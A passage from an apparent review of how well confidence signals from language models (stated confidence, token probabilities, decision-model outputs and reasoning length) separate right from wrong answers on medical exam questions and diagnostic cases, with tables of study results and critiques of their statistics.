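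Dai and Wang report higher AUROCs, from 0.74 to 0.88, but at least one is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it wrote 100 and on 78% of all questions, so a reply of 100 was almost no evidence that its answer was correct. If the three tests were a single set, those figures would limit Gemini's AUROC to about 0.57, well below the reported 0.79. They also found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model.

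### Twelve models on licensing questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five specialties. Only 655 were original licensing exam questions, and GPT-4 reworded each of them twice to produce the rest, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The models gave a percentage for every answer option, adding up to 100 for each question. The table shows half of the models.

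| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Less accurate models tended to state higher confidence (*r* = −0.40). A hospital that chose GPT-3.5 over GPT-4o for its higher stated confidence would get the worse model. The reported *P* value of 0.001 overstates the significance, because a correlation of −0.40 across 12 models could easily arise by chance. That value is consistent with a calculation that counts each model once per specialty, which gives 60 points that are not independent.

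A doctor using one model needs to know whether that model is more confident when it is right. Omar and colleagues found that confidence was barely higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The largest gap was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, although the abstract gives GPT-4o's 5.4 as the maximum. They do not report AUROC, but if confidence scores were normally distributed, GPT-4o's means and standard deviations would imply an AUROC of about 0.60. GPT-4's gap of 1.2 points would imply 0.51, which is practically chance.

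Mixing the two comparisons can reverse the apparent relationship between confidence and correctness. If we pool the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, mean confidence is 71% for right answers and 75% for wrong ones, because most of the wrong answers come from the model that states higher confidence. From the pooled data alone, a reader would conclude that more confident answers are more likely to be wrong, which is false for GPT-4o.

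Kotelanski and colleagues found a wider gap within one model. GPT-4's stated confidence averaged 79% when its diagnosis was correct and 64% when it was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. It was still badly overconfident, averaging 69% confidence overall when only 42% of its diagnoses were correct. The second call may have helped, but their cases were also free-text and much harder, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of the prompt.

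### Six models on MedMCQA

Boie and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 on 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties, or 2,000 per model. They calculated accuracy and ECE within each specialty and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
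| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Within the GPT-5 family, the full model was better calibrated than the two smaller ones. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to mean much.

The main text gives neither mean confidence nor AUROC. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so GPT-5's must have been between about 85% and 97%. The ECE cannot replace the missing AUROC, however. If GPT-5 had given a confidence of 91 for every question, its ECE would have been at most about 0.043, better than the 0.063 it achieved, but its confidence would not have distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

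### What newer models changed

The clearest improvement is in how closely average confidence matches accuracy. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 82% to 84% of questions correctly and stated average confidence slightly below that, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident. The two MedMCQA studies used different prompts, and both found GPT-5 better calibrated than GPT-4o.

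The gap between right and wrong answers has improved less. Several studies of medical images report it for recent models:

| Task | Model | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma photographs | GPT-5 | 82.7% | 75.2% |
| Melanoma photographs | Grok 4 | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| Melanoma photographs | Gemini 3 | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | ChatGPT | 75.1% | 72.7% |
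| Heart tracings (ECGs) | Gemini | 93.9% | 92.7% |

*From ABCD to AI* reported the melanoma results, and *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* reported the heart results. Gaps of seven or eight points are larger than any Omar and colleagues found, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to the newer models. The three models in the melanoma study were right on 65% to 71% of images. When Gemini missed a melanoma, its confidence averaged 84.6%, so a doctor who trusted high confidence would have sent some of those patients home. On text questions, *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found correlations between confidence and accuracy of −0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, neither distinguishable from zero.

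No one company's models were better calibrated in every study. Boie and colleagues found Claude well calibrated and Gemini overconfident, but in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Gemini Pro 3 was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.08 compared with 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7. Their Brier scores were nearly equal, so Gemini's probabilities were not clearly better overall.

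### Specialty and difficulty

Boie and colleagues found an average ECE across six models of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. They recommend reporting calibration by specialty. However, skin also had the highest accuracy and preventive medicine the lowest, and they did not control for difficulty. A model that reported 92% confidence on every question would have an ECE of 0.03 on skin with 95% accuracy and 0.14 on preventive medicine with 78% accuracy. The threefold difference may therefore reflect how hard the questions were rather than anything particular to the specialty.

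*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) deliberately varied the difficulty of 45 artificial cases in which a patient's memory problems came from either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression. Each case was presented with three prompts. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, stated lower confidence when the evidence was weak or incomplete. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but that figure is based on only seven errors in 108 answers. Five of the seven came from cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's disease and some conflicting signs of depression. The model was underconfident overall, but on those cases its mean confidence was 73% and its accuracy was 44%. In an exploratory comparison, the confidence of stronger GPT models was not consistently better at separating right from wrong answers.

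Telling a model that a case may be incomplete is a weaker test than removing information. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added increasingly strong warnings to their questions, and accuracy hardly changed. They treat steady confidence under these warnings as a failure, but the questions still contained everything needed to answer them, so a model had little reason to lower its stated confidence. In a second experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and some models kept choosing a wrong option with high confidence. Scoring the new option as correct is also imperfect, because the case may contain enough information to identify an answer that is missing from the list.

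*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) followed a system that interviewed patients of a primary care clinic. The model's confidence rose as the conversations went on, but higher confidence was not associated with a more accurate diagnosis. The analysis was exploratory, so it cannot rule out a modest association.

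## Token probabilities as a confidence signal

When models state their confidence in text, they tend to write the same few numbers whatever the case. Token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so exact ties are rarer. However, they measure how likely the model was to write a piece of text, not how likely a diagnosis is to be correct.

### From many tokens to one number

For a multiple-choice question, the simplest measure is the probability of the answer letter. Suppose that when the model is about to answer, A has a probability of 0.60, B 0.15, C 0.05 and D 0.02. The remaining 0.18 belongs to tokens that are not options, such as "The". A researcher can use the 0.60 directly or divide it by the total for the four letters:

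confidence in A = *p*(A) / [*p*(A) + *p*(B) + *p*(C) + *p*(D)] = 0.60 / 0.82 = 0.73

Entropy over the options also reflects how the remaining probability is spread across the other letters. It uses the same formula as entropy over repeated answers, but the shares come from the token probabilities of a single run. Here it is 1.15 bits, out of a maximum of 2 for four options.

A free-text diagnosis usually has several tokens, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_L, and the researcher must combine them:

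mean token probability = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_L) / *L*

minimum token probability = min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_L)

sequence likelihood = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L)^(−1/*L*)

Sequence likelihood is the probability of the whole answer, word for word. It tends to penalise long answers, because each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a likelihood of 0.60, which is lower than the 0.64 from two tokens at 0.80. Perplexity, which corrects for length, equals 1 when every token is certain and rises as the tokens become less probable, so a low value means high confidence.

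### Why a letter is easier to score than a diagnosis

Ren and colleagues give an example in which averaging hides the model's uncertainty. The model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, which is poisoning by drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The name took five tokens ("Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity"). The model was very uncertain about the first, but once it had written "Ant", the rest of the name was highly predictable. The mean token probability was 0.754, which would suggest that the model was fairly confident.

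If the last four tokens had a probability of 0.90 each, the first must have had 0.17. The table compares this answer with a correct diagnosis of gout for another patient, assuming that "gout" is one token with a probability of 0.60.

| Measure | Anticholinergic toxicity (wrong) | Gout (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity (lower is more confident) | 1.55 | 1.67 |
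| Minimum token probability | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The mean and perplexity rank the wrong diagnosis above the correct one, while the minimum and sequence likelihood rank them correctly. But the minimum and sequence likelihood can also mislead, because the model may only be splitting probability between names for the same illness, such as the three names for Pompe disease.

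The example doesn't show that the mean is the worst choice. When Ren and colleagues tested ten token measures on free-text diagnoses by Llama-3.1, the mean was among those that discriminated well on DDXPlus. Token entropy, or how spread out the model's probabilities were at each step, had an AUROC of 0.766 on MedQA cases without answer options but 0.501 on DDXPlus. As they revealed more of each case over six stages, average confidence based on perplexity correlated with accuracy at 0.98 on MedQA and 0.51 on DDXPlus. With so few stages, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with no relationship.

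An answer letter avoids most of these problems. It is one token, all the names for a disease share it, and the program can compare it directly with the few other letters. But its probability still depends on the layout of the question. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, tested 23 models on 15 medical datasets. They wrote the start of each language model's answer so that the next token would be an option, then compared the probabilities of the options.

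They then changed the questions' format without changing the medical content. For Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, replacing the option letters with numbers changed 3.5% of answers, and reordering the options changed 6.3%. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option changed 12.4%. For Baichuan-M3, a much larger medical model, the same changes altered 6.4%, 16.6% and 33.9% of answers.

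### Nine models on licensing questions

The most direct test of answer-letter probability in medicine is *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025). They gave nine models 2,522 questions from MedQA's United States set and asked for an answer letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o. They used the letter's raw probability, without dividing it by the total probability of all the options, because they wanted the simplest measure a user could obtain.

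For each model, they also found the threshold that maximised the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. The last four columns of the table are for token probability.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Threshold | Wrong answers above threshold | Accuracy above | Accuracy below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% | 13% | 98% | 66% |
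| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% | 9.6% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 100% | 17% | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 91% | 27% | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2-27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 100% | 19% | 85% | 47% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 100% | 26% | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 91% | 29% | 78% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 12% | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% | 37% | 73% | 45% |

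Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for every model, and all nine differences were significant by DeLong's paired test. Bentegeac and colleagues give the range for token probability as 0.71 to 0.87 in their text, but their table lists 0.70 for GPT-3.5. The AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

For GPT-4o, the difference would matter to a doctor. The threshold on token probability accepts about 72% of its answers, and 2% of those are wrong. The best threshold on stated confidence accepts about 62%, and 5% of those are wrong. However, two thirds of the answers that the token threshold sends for checking are correct. These results are somewhat optimistic because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they used to evaluate it.

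Token probability needs recalibrating before anyone reads it as a percentage. GPT-4o's threshold was 100% after rounding, so an answer with a probability of 99% would fall below it, in a group that was right only 66% of the time. All nine models tended to be overconfident, especially the smaller ones. Gemma 2-9B's token probability had a Brier score of 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every answer a probability of 50%, even though its AUROC was 0.74.

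Token probability also beat stated confidence on Indian, French and Chinese-language exams, and with different prompts and a temperature of 0.5. It was weakest for small models on questions from mainland China, where its AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B. More accurate models also tended to have higher AUROCs on the American questions. Lucky guesses by the weaker models probably explain part of that trend.

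### The probability of a word and the probability of a disease

All these questions were written to be answerable, with the correct answer among the options. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) instead used the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians had reviewed the charts and decided who had sepsis (43% of patients), an arrhythmia (16%) or congestive heart failure (11%). The team turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph and asked Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B whether the patient had each disease, with A for yes and B for no. They took the probability of A, relative to B, as the probability of disease.

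The average AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The probability of "yes" always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so it was nearly the same for a patient with sepsis and one without. Asking the models to state the probability instead gave an average AUROC of 0.51. A conventional machine-learning program that Gao and colleagues trained on the same kind of data did better for all three diseases.

AUROC has a different meaning here than in the exam studies. It compares patients who have the disease with patients who don't, whereas Bentegeac and colleagues compared correct answers with wrong ones, so the results don't contradict each other. Gao and colleagues argue that a doctor needs the pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before test results are known. This depends on how common the disease is among similar patients. A language model learns which words tend to follow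 others, and that training doesn't force the probability of "yes" to match the share of similar patients who have sepsis.

That argument is sound, but the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The conventional program learned from patients at the same hospital, while the language models received no examples. The inputs were also long lists of measurements, which suit a language model less well than a written case. Du and colleagues found that even Jev, whose developer trained it to return calibrated probabilities, did poorly on numerical data. On one dataset its accuracy was at most 28%, while always choosing the most common category would have achieved 53.5%.

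Gao and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier on the language models' internal values. For sepsis, it did nearly as well as the one trained on the raw data. The internal values therefore kept useful information about the patient that the probability of "yes" did not reflect. The models still may not have recognised the sepsis, because the classifier could have learned to recognise it from measurements that the internal values merely preserved.

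### After a long chain of thought

Bentegeac and colleagues asked for the answer letter immediately, without any reasoning first. If a model reasons first, the probability of the letter depends on the reasoning as well as the case. Once a chain of thought has concluded that the newborn has botulism, the letter for botulism will have a probability close to 1, even if the conclusion was doubtful.

The probability of answer A given only the case is an average over all the chains *r* that the model might write:

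*p*(A | case) = Σᵣ *p*(*r* | case) × *p*(A | *r*, case)

Suppose 60% of reasoning chains lead to Pompe disease and 40% to botulism, and each chain gives its own conclusion a probability of 0.99. A researcher who reads the answer letter's probability from one run will see 0.99 whichever diagnosis that run reaches. But the probability of Pompe disease averaged over the chains is only about 0.60, which the researcher could estimate from the share of many runs that give that answer.

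Althoubi reports a similar pattern from Bahuguna's study of hard science questions. Runs that disagreed with the majority still gave their answers with a median margin of 20.5 nats, or odds of roughly 800 million to one. They were about as certain as the runs in the majority.

Althoubi found that the signal can reverse. He fitted a formula that combines six signals to predict whether an answer is correct. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the log-probability of the answer was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the formula therefore treated a higher answer probability as evidence of an error. He suggests that the probability then measures how firmly the chain of reasoning had settled on an answer, even a wrong one.

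Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative both without reasoning (−0.080) and with it (−0.379). A negative weight describes the effect of answer probability after the formula has accounted for the other five signals, including agreement, so answer probability on its own could still be slightly higher for correct answers. The formula was fitted to mathematics problems, so the sign could differ for diagnoses.

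Still, token measures varied widely in his tests. Within a single model, the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 depending on the test. Averaging token probabilities over the whole chain would include the model's uncertainty while reasoning, but the average can also vary with the chain's length.

### Who can read the probabilities

Not all commercial providers return token probabilities. In May 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models because their services did not return them. OpenAI's service returned them, and its interface can list up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position.

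The list of token probabilities is easy to misread. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked GPT-4.1 to score a text from 1 to 10. The model wrote 8, but the list gave "8" a probability of about 0.00000000001, well below that of "7". The probabilities in the post add up to far less than 1, so the developer was probably looking at the wrong position or missing the most likely token. The same mistake in a hospital's software would make the confidence score for every diagnosis meaningless.

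Token probabilities have not become easier to obtain with newer models. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, requested them from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off but got incomplete results, so they used the probabilities that the model wrote in its answer instead.

### Models that return option probabilities directly

Decision models, such as Jev from the rheumatology study, are another way to obtain a probability. Jev reads the case and the listed answers in a single pass. TypeSafe AI released it in September 2026, and it was the first decision model to become popular. OpenAI now offers a similar service for its GPT-6 Luna model, and Microsoft and Cloudflare have released their own decision models.

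*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 MedQA questions. AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901. The table shows six of the models, with the error rate among answers with a probability of at least 0.90.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Answers at 0.90 or above | Wrong among these |
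|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 88.3% | 0.901 | 877 | 1.7% |
| Decider V1.1 27B | 87.8% | 0.901 | 963 | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 0.895 | 979 | 2.7% |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 0.811 | 1,017 | 10.8% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 0.791 | 752 | 12.8% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 | 199 | 3.0% |

Solar Decide Flash and Kev 4B have almost the same AUROC, but at a threshold of 0.90, Solar Decide Flash makes four times as many errors per accepted answer. Kev 4B has a lower error rate because it accepts far fewer answers, so thresholds don't transfer between decision models either.

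Even a good signal may not make up for a less accurate model. GPT-6.1 Sol, which writes its answers as text, got 96.9% of the same questions right, so a doctor who accepted all of its answers would be wrong on 3.1% of them. Jev's error rate of 1.7% is lower, but it applies to only 69% of the questions.

Jev's probability for its chosen answer also varied slightly between runs. It was identical in all three runs on only 45% of questions, though the average change between two runs was about 0.015. An answer near the threshold could therefore pass on one run and go to a doctor on the next.

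Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that Jev's probabilities separated right from wrong answers less well on diagnostic cases than on exam questions. Their AUROC was 0.845 on 1,373 exam questions but 0.645 on 915 difficult cases from published case reports. On those cases, Jev gave only 17% of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 76% of these were right. The probabilities that GPT-6 Sol wrote in its answers had an AUROC of 0.768. It gave 71% of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 91% of these were right.

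This doesn't contradict Bentegeac and colleagues, who compared two signals from the same model. Here the signals came from different models, and GPT-6 Sol was much more accurate on these cases. The cases may also have been unusually hard to rank, because the benchmark's creators had removed those that language models solved easily and based the wrong options on reasoning models' mistakes.

Madrid-García and colleagues found a similar drop for Jev in their smaller rheumatology study, but not for every model. In the English version, Jev's AUROC was 0.916 on exam questions and 0.737 on the 52 diagnostic cases. For Clef, Cloudflare's model, the values were 0.789 and 0.800. Jev's 95% interval on the diagnostic cases is wide, from 0.60 to 0.86, because there were so few cases.

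Asking about each option separately can improve a model's probabilities. Du and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each option and divided each "yes" probability by the total across all options. In their example, appendicitis gets 0.84 and the other three diagnoses get 0.02 each, so the score for appendicitis is 0.84/0.90, or 0.93. Selecting answers by this score gave higher accuracy than selecting them by Jev's ordinary probabilities at every threshold they tried, although not every model benefited.

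Dividing by the sum can also hide the fact that the model rejected every diagnosis. If the four "yes" probabilities were 0.09, 0.01, 0 and 0, the first diagnosis would still get 0.90. A doctor who saw the undivided values would know that the right diagnosis may not be on the list.

Adding a "None of the above" option has helped little so far when the correct diagnosis is missing. Madrid-García and colleagues added one to the 18 rheumatology cases with this problem. GPT-6 Luna chose it in four of them, while Jev and GPT-6 Sol never did.

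## Length of the chain of thought

Counting the characters in a response requires neither token probabilities nor an extra query. Kotelanski and colleagues averaged this count over the 11 runs for each case. They expected longer responses to be correct more often.

Contrary to the original hypothesis, responses were slightly shorter when the majority diagnosis was correct, averaging 1,094 characters compared with 1,107 when it was wrong. The difference of 13 characters, or 1.2%, was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but the AUROC was only 0.59, presumably with shorter responses counted as more confident. It would have been 0.41 with longer responses counted as more confident, as originally hypothesized. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.67 for the AUROC of 0.59, so length was barely better than chance.

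A statistically significant difference can still be useless for a single patient, because a *p* value depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the difference. The reported *p* value implies that average length varied between cases with a standard deviation of about 40 characters, three times the gap between correct and wrong diagnoses. If the lengths were normally distributed, a doctor who checked every case above 1,100 characters would check 57% of the wrong diagnoses and 44% of the correct ones. About 64% of the checked diagnoses would be wrong, compared with 58% of all diagnoses. With four times as many cases and the same averages, the *p* value would fall below 0.00001, but these percentages would not change.

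The prompt probably kept the rationales similar in length. Its worked example, a case of Behçet's disease, had a seven-sentence rationale, which gave GPT-4 a template for length as well as style. The standard deviation of response length was 40 characters, less than 4% of the average, so easy and hard cases got rationales of nearly the same length.

### Longer reasoning on harder cases

Prompted reasoning can vary more than this. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested GPT-4o and three other models on clinical text tasks and sorted each model's answers into ten groups by the number of words in the reasoning. Scores fell as the reasoning grew longer, but scores on the same items also fell when the models answered without reasoning. Long reasoning could not have caused that second decline, so the items that drew long reasoning were harder to begin with.

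A reasoning model has even more freedom, since it can keep writing until it settles on an answer. In *Medmarks*, reasoning models of different sizes and from different developers typically wrote more tokens on medical questions they got wrong. Part of this pattern may come from responses that were cut off at the token limit. Mirothinker 1.5 30B, one of the models with many very long wrong responses, reached its 32,000-token limit in 13% of evaluations. A response cut off before it gives an answer has the maximum length and will normally be marked wrong, so cutoffs alone can make length look like a sign of error.

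The differences can be much larger than 1.2%. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models on four benchmarks and found that the median chain of thought was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for correct ones. However, the lengths overlapped too much to judge from length alone whether a single answer was correct.

The pattern also has exceptions. *MedReflect* (2025), which trained a medical model to correct its own reasoning, found that right and wrong answers had almost the same average length on MedQA and PubMedQA. On a set of genetics questions, correct responses were substantially longer. Outside medicine, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models scored slightly better with longer reasoning, though the correlations were below 0.2.

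Shortening the reasoning may not prevent errors, even where long reasoning accompanies them. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) reports that answers scored 0.87 with four reasoning steps and 0.66 with more than six, and proposes four steps as a practical upper limit. But difficult cases may need more steps, which this limit would cut off.

### Trace length in reasoning models

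The main evidence for length as a confidence signal comes from Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025). *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* used ten datasets to compare Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, with four reasoning models built from it. Averaged over the datasets, trace length (the length of the chain of thought) had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.63 for the ordinary model, depending on the prompt, and 0.65 to 0.76 for the reasoning models. Althoubi, citing the 2026 conference version, gives the ranges as 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.62 to 0.79.

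Three of the datasets are medical. One of them, MediQ, gives the model only the first three facts about a patient before asking a multiple-choice question. The table shows AUROCs for prompts that also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. The values for reasoning models are averages over the four such models.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, length | Ordinary model, stated confidence | Reasoning models, length | Reasoning models, stated confidence | Reasoning models, both |
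|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| MediQ | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| MedMCQA | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

For the reasoning models, trace length was about as good a signal of correctness as stated confidence, and it doesn't require asking the model for a number. Devic and colleagues combined the two by converting each to standard deviations from its average and subtracting length from confidence. A response one standard deviation above average on both therefore scores 0. The combination usually did better than either signal alone, so the two carry partly different information.

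These results may overstate how well length predicts correctness, because responses were limited to 4,096 tokens and any that were cut off would have been long and probably wrong. All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family. Both signals were weaker on sets of questions that the models mostly got wrong. This matters for unusual cases, because GPT-4's accuracy on the journal's case records was 42%, near the bottom of the study's range of 37% to 90%.

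### Training, difficulty or answer format

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training changes the relationship between length and correctness. Althoubi disagrees, citing evidence from mathematics. On MATH-500, the AUROC of length averaged 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four non-reasoning models. The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training.

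He attributes this to the answer format. AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics problems with open answers, where length varies widely, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The mathematics results show that length can be a good signal without reasoning training. But format cannot explain the improvement in the table above, because the ordinary and reasoning models answered the same questions. Free-text diagnosis also has no answer options, yet length was a poor signal there for GPT-4, so an open answer isn't enough if the reasoning hardly varies in length.

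The training algorithm might also explain why length predicts correctness. GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the length of the response, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token. Devic and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with and without this division. The average AUROC of length across their ten datasets rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with the division and to 0.591 without it. The division is therefore not the whole explanation, though neither increase is large. On MedQA, AUROC fell slightly without the division, from 0.599 to 0.584.

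Length might also only identify hard questions, which would still help a hospital decide which patients to check. But there is some evidence that it helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones even among questions of similar difficulty. When Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty, length predicted correctness better than chance within each group. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared attempts at the same mathematics or science question and found that shorter ones were more often correct.

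One possible reason is that long traces contain more points where the model could have continued in very different ways. Devic and colleagues call the words at these points, such as "maybe" and "wait", forking tokens. For one reasoning model on MedQA, the count of "maybe" had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.795 for length. They chose "maybe" because it performed best of 50 words on the same questions, which favours it somewhat. Althoubi found that such counts may add no information beyond length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a count of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 once he removed the part of the count that length could predict.

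Length also transferred poorly between datasets. For all eight models, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on Althoubi's other four tests than on MATH-500. For six of the models, it fell more than the AUROC of any other signal. Two of the four tests are multiple-choice, so answer format accounts for part of the drop, and none of the tests is specifically medical. A threshold in tokens is even less reliable, because models differ in how much they usually write. Updating a model can also change how much it writes. The training methods in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) changed the lengths of both right and wrong answers to mathematics problems.

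### Is token confidence mostly length?

A signal computed over a whole chain of thought can reflect its length without anyone intending it. DeepConf, a method for choosing among several chains, first measures confidence at each token from the probabilities of the *k* most likely candidates:

token confidence = −(1/*k*) × Σⱼ log *p*ⱼ

The value is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the log probabilities of the others are then very negative. DeepConf averages the value over every stretch of 2,048 consecutive tokens and scores the chain by the lowest of these averages.

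Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this score on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 16 chains for each from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC computed within each problem, then averaged over problems.

| Signal | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length (shorter is better) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
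| DeepConf score with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of chain length and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This difference was no better than chance on either test.

The cause is that a longer chain has more chances to include a stretch of low confidence. If each stretch had an independent 10% chance of falling below some level, a chain with ten stretches would have a 65% chance of containing at least one that did. Real stretches overlap, but the effect also appeared within single chains. As a chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest 2,048-token average kept falling, and it fell much less when Mallappa shuffled the tokens. Confidence drifts slowly through a chain, so averaging over 2,048 tokens does not smooth out the dips.

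This test had only 31 problems from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K with both right and wrong chains to compare, and the DeepConf paper reported gains with much larger models. The result also doesn't apply to the answer-letter probabilities that Bentegeac and colleagues measured on exam questions, because those models wrote no reasoning first. But a medical study that averages token probabilities over a chain of thought should also report the AUROC of chain length alone.

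### Graders biased by length

Length can also affect the results through the grading. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski and colleagues, 2025) showed that AUROC is systematically distorted when both the grader and the signal depend on length, because predicting the grader's mistakes then counts in the signal's favor.

Suppose a model makes 50 correct and 50 wrong diagnoses, and half the answers in each group are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 10 of the 25 long correct answers, it accepts 25 short and 15 long answers and rejects 25 short and 35 long ones. Random grading errors would have left the AUROC at 0.5, but these errors raise it to 0.60, about the value in the GPT-4 study, without any change in the model's answers.

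This bias probably did not produce the GPT-4 result, because the prompt asked for a diagnosis in under ten words and physicians graded the answers. Althoubi avoided most of the problem by matching short final answers exactly. But he counted a response as wrong when his program could not match it to an option, and those responses tended to be longer, especially for the Gemma models. Devic and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, but the answers were multiple-choice, which leaves less room for grading errors than free-text diagnoses would.

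### Length and hesitation on clinical questions

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested whether reasoning traces reveal errors on clinical questions. As a case study within a larger benchmark, they gave 1,810 multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. For each response, they counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the trace.

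One trace illustrates what the counts measure. DeepSeek was asked which heart murmur a tall 28-year-old man with ripping chest pain was likely to have. It named a tear in the aorta as the likely cause of the pain and wrote "Wait" several times as it returned to the type of murmur this would cause. It also stated that none of the options was a diastolic murmur, although option B was. The explanation after the trace contains none of this hesitation.

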